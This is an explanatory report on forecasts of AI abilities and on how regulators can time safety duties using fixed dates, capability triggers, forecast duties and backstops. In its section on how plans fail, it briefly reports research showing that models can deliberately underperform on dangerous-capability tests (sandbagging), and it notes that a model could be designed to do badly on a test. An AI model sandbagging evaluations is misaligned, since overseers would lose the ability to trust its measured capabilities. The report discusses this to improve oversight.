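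They also point out that a count of users does not measure how much each person uses AI. By Todd's figures, people were using AI for 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025. That was more than the 4 per cent most forecasters had expected, but still a small share for a product with so many users.

Programming is a good test of the argument, because AI is very good at it and programmers need no licence to use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the upper figure, each release took more than twice as much coding as before. Releases and downloads probably lagged because people still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade others to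 use it.

This is good evidence for a lag, but not for one lasting decades. A 30 per cent rise in releases is large for any new tool, and download counts exclude software that companies write for themselves. Revenue also grew faster than even the enthusiasts in Epoch AI's survey expected. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Customers evidently found the systems useful enough to pay for. However, Todd acknowledges that AI has had no large effect yet on national output or employment.

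The argument is weakest inside the AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research without waiting for customers to reorganise. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives reasons for caution: researchers have to deal with unclear goals, and it takes a long time to learn whether a new idea has improved a model. In a pilot study that the report cites, AI forecasting experts gave a 20 per cent chance that, in the next few years, six years' worth of progress would be made in two, while superforecasters gave 8 per cent.

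### What the current dates refer to

Many forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. Their dates range from next year to the next century, partly because forecasters define AGI differently.

In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that he means an AI agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expects "full AGI", which could also manage exceptional feats such as devising new scientific theories, three to six years later.

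His fellow co-founder Demis Hassabis uses a definition close to full AGI and expects it in two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. In 2025 Hassabis said three to five years. The midpoint of each range is about 2029, so his date has a slide rate near zero, unlike Musk's dates for driverless cars.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers something broader, AGI. To qualify, a system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks. More than half of the institute's panel must also agree that such a system exists.

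| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, 2026 | The full range of human mental abilities | Two to three years |
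| Expert panel, April to May 2026 | The institute's AGI | Median 2050 |
| Superforecasters, April to May 2026 | The institute's AGI | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines able to do every task better and more cheaply | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation better and more cheaply | Median 2116 |

The panel's medians assume that AGI will arrive before 2100, which the typical expert considered 80 per cent likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI reaches 50 per cent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts gave conditional probabilities of 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so this happens in about 2057. That date is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it shows that reporting the result as "2050" makes AGI sound closer than the unconditional estimate does.

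The last two rows show how much wording can matter. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, yet the researchers' dates were 69 years apart. In the definition that VentureBeat quotes, an occupation counts as soon as machines could do it, even if people still do the work. AI Impacts, which organised the survey, told people answering the question about tasks to think of "feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) nonetheless attributes the later date partly to the time that economic deployment takes. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two answers, since neither wording is clearly better.

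Definitions seem to explain less of the gap between Legg and the panel. Legg gives minimal AGI an even chance of arriving before the end of 2027, about 23 years before the panel's median. Adding the three to six years he allows for full AGI still leaves 17 to 20 years unexplained. The panel's extra conditions on cost, sale and agreement may account for some of that, but finding out how much would require asking Legg and the panel about the same event.

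The rest is a real disagreement about the speed of progress, clearest between the panel and Lifland's group. The group's milestone is AI that can do all white-collar work and outdo top experts at virtually every task, a higher standard than the panel's. The group still gives it a 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028, while the panel's answers imply only about a 20 per cent chance of the panel's easier milestone by 2039. Lifland's group relies heavily on an estimate by METR, published after the panel had answered, that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic.

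*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that forecasters tended to move their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. In August 2026 the most optimistic member of Lifland's group gave an even chance of reaching the AI researcher milestone before 2029, and by November all the members thought 2027 likely. Because these dates can move by more than a year in three months, they are a weak basis for a fixed plan.

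The panel's near-term forecasts have also proved too slow. In spring 2026 its experts expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. This is a reason to think the panel's forecast of 2050 is too late, though performance on software tasks is weak evidence of how soon AI could do every lawyer's or manager's job at an acceptable price.

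## How to write AI governance plans when dates are uncertain

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will gain some abilities, and their predicted dates can shift by more than a year within a few months. Legislators and companies still have to decide when a safety duty should begin. Their existing plans use time in four ways.

| Kind of plan | How it uses time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The duty begins on a set day | EU duties for high-risk AI, from December 2027 |
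| Capability trigger | The duty begins when a test shows that AI can do something | AI companies' safety frameworks |
| Forecast duty | A company must estimate when its AI will reach the next level of risk | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| Sudden action | A government gives an order with immediate effect | US controls on two Anthropic models, June 2026 |

A trigger is an observed condition that brings a rule into effect, whatever the date.

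### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and puts heavy duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems. These systems are either for listed uses, such as hiring, education and biometric identification, or part of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Makers must control the quality of their data, document how the system works and make sure a person can oversee it. The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for the products.

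Companies expected to rely on harmonised standards, which turn these general duties into specific checks. The law presumes that a company following such a standard complies. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that they missed both that date and a revised one of August 2025. The first standard, on how companies manage quality, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still unfinished. The slip ratio for the full set is therefore at least 1.7.

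In November 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* sought to delay the duties until the Commission decided that enough standards or other guidance existed. The law firm CMS explains in *Digital omnibus on AI* that the duties would start six months after that decision for listed uses and 12 months after it for products. The proposal also set backstop dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, when the duties would start even without a decision.

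The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both rejected the trigger and kept only the two dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They feared companies would not know when the rules would start, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date finally adopted | Delay |
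|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Parts of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have applied. For the listed uses, the date slipped by 1.3 years over the 2.1 years between the two laws, a slide rate of 0.6.

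The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to member states' lateness in setting up enforcement authorities. Neither reason concerns what AI can do. Employers and schools were already using AI systems covered by the rules, so the delay also postponed protection against existing risks.

The legislators probably lost little by rejecting the trigger. It could only have made the duties start earlier, and to do that for the listed uses, the Commission would have had to declare the guidance ready before 2 June 2027. That would have been hard, since only one standard was finished by October 2026. The Commission could have relied on its own guidelines instead, but that freedom helped make the start date unpredictable.

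Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later date does not change those demands. But the delay may let some systems launched during the extra 16 months escape the new duties indefinitely. A company that lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the new date can generally keep selling that design without meeting the duties, unless it changes the design significantly.

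The same regulation bans AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban did not have to wait for technical standards and took effect on 2 December 2026, little more than four months after the regulation came into force.

Illinois has also chosen a fixed date. A law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced AI to have independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). That leaves about a year and a half to train auditors and agree on what they should check. If this work runs as late as the European standards, Illinois will have to either start audits without agreed methods or postpone them.

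### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a kind of plan that does not name a year. If an AI model gains a certain dangerous ability, its developer must have certain protections in place, delaying the model if necessary. In one of the paper's examples, a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, so its developer would have to make sure that users could not easily get that help.

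People who disagree about when such an ability will arrive can still accept the same commitment, because most of the burden comes only if the ability appears. This is the commitment's main advantage over a date. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, was writing about promises companies were already starting to make. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. Each framework lists dangerous abilities and the protections they call for.

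In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model could give substantial help to people trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this. A rule that requires protections when a danger can't be ruled out is harder to avoid with a weak test, because a company must still act if it learns nothing from its tests.

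The Commission's proposed trigger depended instead on whether officials and standards bodies had finished their work, so it could have stayed unmet while AI became more dangerous. Such a trigger needs a backstop date far more than a trigger that depends on the AI itself.

### The EU's duty to forecast

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose drafting was led by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, requires companies that sign it to estimate when they will reach the next risk tier. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on the most capable general-purpose models.

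A company that signs must divide severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks, into tiers and describe the protections each tier would need. For each risk, it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or forecasts made with other companies. The company must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document for companies to adapt, includes a section for these estimates.

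The duty gives a company a reason to plan protections before it needs them. It also gives early warning to the EU's AI Office, which receives the full document within five business days. But each estimate covers only one company's models, while a government usually needs to know when the first model from any company will reach a tier. Suppose five companies each put their own chance of reaching it by 2028 at 10 per cent. If their chances were independent, the chance of at least one reaching it would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. AI companies use similar methods, so the true figure would be between 10 and 41 per cent.

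The estimates may also be biased, because a late date lets a company put off expensive protections and an early one may impress investors. The code treats information about future plans as "subject to change", much as American agencies do in the Unified Agenda.

Companies must review their frameworks at least once every 12 months and log every change with its date and the reason for it. The review covers whether the framework is adequate and whether the company followed it, but not whether the company's earlier estimates were right. The AI Office could check those estimates by keeping each version of the framework and calculating every company's slip and slide rate. After a few years it would know which companies' dates to correct and in which direction.

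### The American controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

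The US controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in their last week the government let a few approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the reversal showed how hard it is to sustain such a restriction while similar models are available elsewhere. Both the safeguards and the availability of similar models may explain the reversal. But if the safeguards were decisive, a published rule could have listed them in advance, and Anthropic might have had them ready before 12 June.

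The one strength of sudden action is that it needs no forecast, so a government can use it against a danger that nobody foresaw. But in this case it was imprecise, since American customers lost access to the models even though the order did not apply to them. With notice, Anthropic could have built a way to check nationality.

Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, took the order as further evidence that the country needs more stable regulation. The government's other AI arrangements are not much easier to plan around. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, had criticised an executive order on AI earlier that month for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. By October the government had still not published its framework for reviewing models, so developers could not prepare for its threshold.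 Conner (2026), writing in Lawfare, noted that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

### Writing the plan

A plan can combine a trigger, a forecast and a date so that each makes up for a weakness in the others. For example, an energy regulator might expect AI to run electricity control rooms one day. Power companies would not need a permit to use such a system, so the regulator would want trained inspectors by the time one exists.

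1. **Name the event that matters.** "AGI" is a poor choice because forecasters define it differently, and the regulator does not need an AI that can also practise law. Its event is that an AI system on sale can run a control room for a full day with no operator.
2. **Choose an observable trigger.** The regulator builds a simulated control room with 50 faults, such as a failed power line. The trigger should come well before the event, so the regulator sets it at the first system to handle 25 of them without help.
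3. **Estimate the preparation time.** Staff expect to need two years to write the inspection manual and train inspectors. The median slip ratio in the autonomy table was 1.5, so the regulator allows three.
4. **Add a backstop date.** Preparation starts on this date even if no system has met the trigger, in case the test is poor or nobody runs it.
5. **Set a review.** The regulator updates its forecast every January. A review can also follow a count instead of a date, as in Utah, where doctors' oversight of AI prescribing loosens after a set number of patients.
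6. **Say who declares the trigger met.** The regulator runs the test itself, because a company that sells the system has a reason to find that it failed. If the regulator publishes no result for a year, the trigger counts as met. Britain's permit law for driverless taxis treats a licensing authority's silence in a similar way.

The trigger starts the preparation, not the inspections, because training inspectors takes three years. If inspections started when a system passed the test, the regulator would need inspectors before it had trained them.

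Even an early trigger may give too little notice. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from 6 to 98 per cent in 14 months, so a trigger set at 10 per cent would have given little more than a year's notice. A regulator that needs three years to prepare also needs a start date based on a forecast.

### The readiness rule

Being ready early wastes money, for instance on inspectors with nothing to inspect. The best date to be ready depends on how that waste compares with the harm to people left unprotected if regulators are late.

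Let *E* be the cost of each year between being ready and the arrival of the capability, and *L* the cost of each year in which the capability exists and the protection does not. Let *F*(*r*) be the chance that the capability has arrived by date *r*. The expected cost of being ready at *r* is:

*C*(*r*) = *E* × (expected years early) + *L* × (expected years late)

Now move *r* slightly later. If the capability has not yet arrived, which has probability 1 − *F*(*r*), the delay saves money at the rate *E*. If it has arrived, the delay costs money at the rate *L*. The expected cost therefore changes at the rate:

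*dC*/*dr* = *L* × *F*(*r*) − *E* × (1 − *F*(*r*))

At first *F*(*r*) is small, so waiting saves money. As *F*(*r*) grows, waiting becomes more expensive, and the cost is lowest where the rate of change is zero:

*F*(*r*) = *E* ÷ (*E* + *L*)

If each year of being late is nine times as bad as each year of being early, the planner should be ready by the 10th percentile of the arrival forecast, the date by which the capability has a 10 per cent chance of having arrived. Work should start early enough to finish by that date. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, and shopkeepers face it when they decide how much of a perishable product to stock.

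The median is the right date only if *E* and *L* are equal. A legislator who sets a safety duty to start on the experts' median forecast date is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that a year without needed protection does no more harm than a year of protection that isn't needed yet.

The preparation time is usually uncertain too. In that case the planner should choose a start date for which the chance that the capability arrives before the work is finished equals *E* ÷ (*E* + *L*). Planning around the average preparation time can leave too little margin if the work sometimes runs very late.

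The rule also assumes that harm builds up steadily. Some harm might come all at once, for example if the first model with a dangerous capability leaks before any protection exists. Let *D* be the size of that loss. If the capability has not yet arrived, waiting a year still saves *E*, but risks *D* if the capability arrives during that year. The planner should then be ready when the chance of arrival in the coming year, given that the capability has not arrived yet, reaches *E* ÷ *D*. If the loss is 20 times the cost of a year of early readiness, that threshold is 5 per cent a year. This version of the rule works when the yearly chance is rising.

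Nobody knows *E* and *L* exactly, but the rule uses only their ratio. The forecast may be a bigger source of error, especially at its early end. Even superforecasters thought it very unlikely that AI would win olympiad gold in 2025, so a published 10th-percentile date for an AI capability may well be too late.

### A worked example

Suppose it is January 2027, and the energy regulator thinks its event is equally likely to happen at any time between the start of 2032 and the start of 2052. Idle inspectors would cost £10 million a year, and faults missed for lack of inspectors would cost £90 million a year.

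Being ready late costs nine times as much as being ready early, so the regulator should be ready by the 10th percentile. That falls two years into the 20-year range, in January 2034. Preparation takes three years, so work should start in January 2031.

The expected cost of this plan is £90 million, of which £81 million is for inspectors who are ready before they are needed. Being ready in January 2032, the first date on which the capability could arrive, would cost £100 million. Aiming for the median date of January 2042 would cost £250 million, because there would be a 50% chance of going without inspectors for up to ten years. Being a little too early is therefore much cheaper here than aiming for the middle of the forecast.

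The forecast itself might be wrong by five years in either direction.

| | Arrival five years earlier | Original forecast | Arrival five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of arrival dates | 2027 to 2047 | 2032 to 2052 | 2037 to 2057 |
| Be ready by | January 2029 | January 2034 | January 2039 |
| Start work by | January 2026 | January 2031 | January 2036 |
| Expected cost of keeping the original plan | £152.5 million | £90 million | £130 million |
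| Expected cost of the best plan still possible | £92.5 million | £90 million | £90 million |

On the earlier forecast, the regulator should have started a year ago. The best it can do is start now and be ready in January 2030, with a 15 per cent chance that the capability arrives first. If it keeps to the original plan instead, the mistake costs £60 million. If the capability is coming five years later, keeping to that plan costs £40 million more than necessary.

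The regulator still needs a good forecast under the readiness rule, since a five-year shift in the forecast moves the start date by five years. But the original plan commits little money before 2031, so the regulator has several yearly reviews in which to notice a shift. The regulator could also write the manual now, which is cheap compared with paying inspectors. If that cut the remaining preparation to one year, then under the original forecast it could wait until January 2033 to start training, and under the earlier forecast it could still meet the January 2029 date.

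Reviews carry a danger of their own. If the forecast moves back a year every year, as Musk's did for a decade, each review will put off the start by another year. The regulator can prevent this by letting reviews bring the start forward freely but requiring a published reason, and a vote of its board, to move it back. Its rule might then read:

"The regulator will begin training inspectors when an AI system on sale first handles 25 of the 50 test faults, or on 1 January 2031, whichever comes first. Inspections become compulsory three years after training begins."

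### How these plans fail

A trigger works only if someone measures whether it has been met. The summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded seven leading AI companies. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as bioterrorism. The other four may have run tests without reporting them, but outsiders could not have known whether a model had passed a threshold. The rule should therefore require the test and set a consequence for not running it.

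Companies can also rewrite a threshold as they approach it. About a week before Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the accompanying security standard, which no longer covered attempts by some employees to steal the model. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research drew attention to the change. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. In February 2026, Time magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped its 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate.

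These changes may have been reasonable. Companies wrote their first thresholds before they knew much about the models, and a company that stops may achieve little if its rivals continue. Still, a commitment that a company can change as soon as it becomes hard to keep gives the public little protection. A government could let companies revise their thresholds but apply each revision only to models whose training starts later. The EU code's dated log of changes would at least make late revisions easy to spot.

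Tests can miss some of a model's abilities. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed techniques such as better prompts and access to tools. Most improved results as much as training the model with more than five times the computing power. A model that fails a test may therefore pass it once users have given it tools. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that models could follow instructions to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while scoring normally on others.

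A missed ability makes the response late. If a regulator tests every *d* years and each test detects the ability with probability *q*, the average delay between arrival and detection is:

delay = *d* × (1/*q* − 1/2)

With a perfect test every six months, the average delay before detection is three months. If the test detects the ability only 60 per cent of the time, the average rises to seven months. The seven-month figure assumes that each test has an independent chance of success. If tests keep failing for the same reason, such as missing tools, detection could take much longer, so it helps to have different teams test the same model.

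Some rules set a numerical threshold too early. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, it may cover hundreds within a few years, although the rules are meant for the most advanced models. The code's drafters had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the rules.

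Computing power is easy to measure, which is a good reason to use it as a first filter. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes a "dual-trigger" approach that combines measures of capability with safety benchmarks, and recommends the most expensive safety tests only for models above a capability threshold. More tests mean more chances to find a dangerous model, but also more results to dispute. A simpler fix is to keep the computing threshold and require the Commission to review it every year.

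A distant deadline can also lead officials and companies to put off preparing. The evidence for this is weaker, since the European standards bodies missed a deadline less than two years away and then another two months away. But the Act's exemption for existing designs rewards companies for launching before the deadline instead of preparing for it. Publishing the start date for preparation alongside the final deadline would give officials and companies something to do sooner. A voluntary phase can also help, and the IMO hopes its voluntary ship code will do so before the binding one.

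### The case for fixed dates

When a duty starts on a fixed date, nobody has to decide whether AI has become dangerous enough to trigger it. Companies can budget for the duty, hire staff and sign contracts with suppliers. They cannot avoid it by designing a model to do badly on a test, or by arguing for months about what the result means. Every company also has the same deadline, whereas a capability trigger can put duties on the developer that tests most carefully while a careless rival carries on without them.

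Members of the European Parliament said they chose fixed dates for predictability and legal certainty, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Two committees backed that position by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Other parts of the AI Act show that fixed dates can be met. Its first bans applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, both as planned, although the code of practice came out only weeks before the second date.

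The high-risk duties show the limits of this certainty. A company that prepared for August 2026 paid for staff and documents more than a year before it needed them, while one that counted on a delay saved the money. Each postponement gives companies more reason to count on another. Legislators can make a date more credible by deciding in advance what applies if the standards are late, such as a shorter list of duties that companies can meet without the standards.

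Fixed dates work best for rules whose preparation the legislator controls, and for harms that already exist. The EU's ban on sexual images made without consent meets both conditions. Fixed dates work less well for an ability that AI does not yet have, because it may arrive before any date that looked sensible when the law passed. For such an ability, the law can set a latest date and add a trigger that can only bring the duty forward. Companies still know the latest date the duty will start, and lose only the assurance that it will not start sooner. The trigger is worth including if a year of missing protection is nine times as bad as a year of idle protection.
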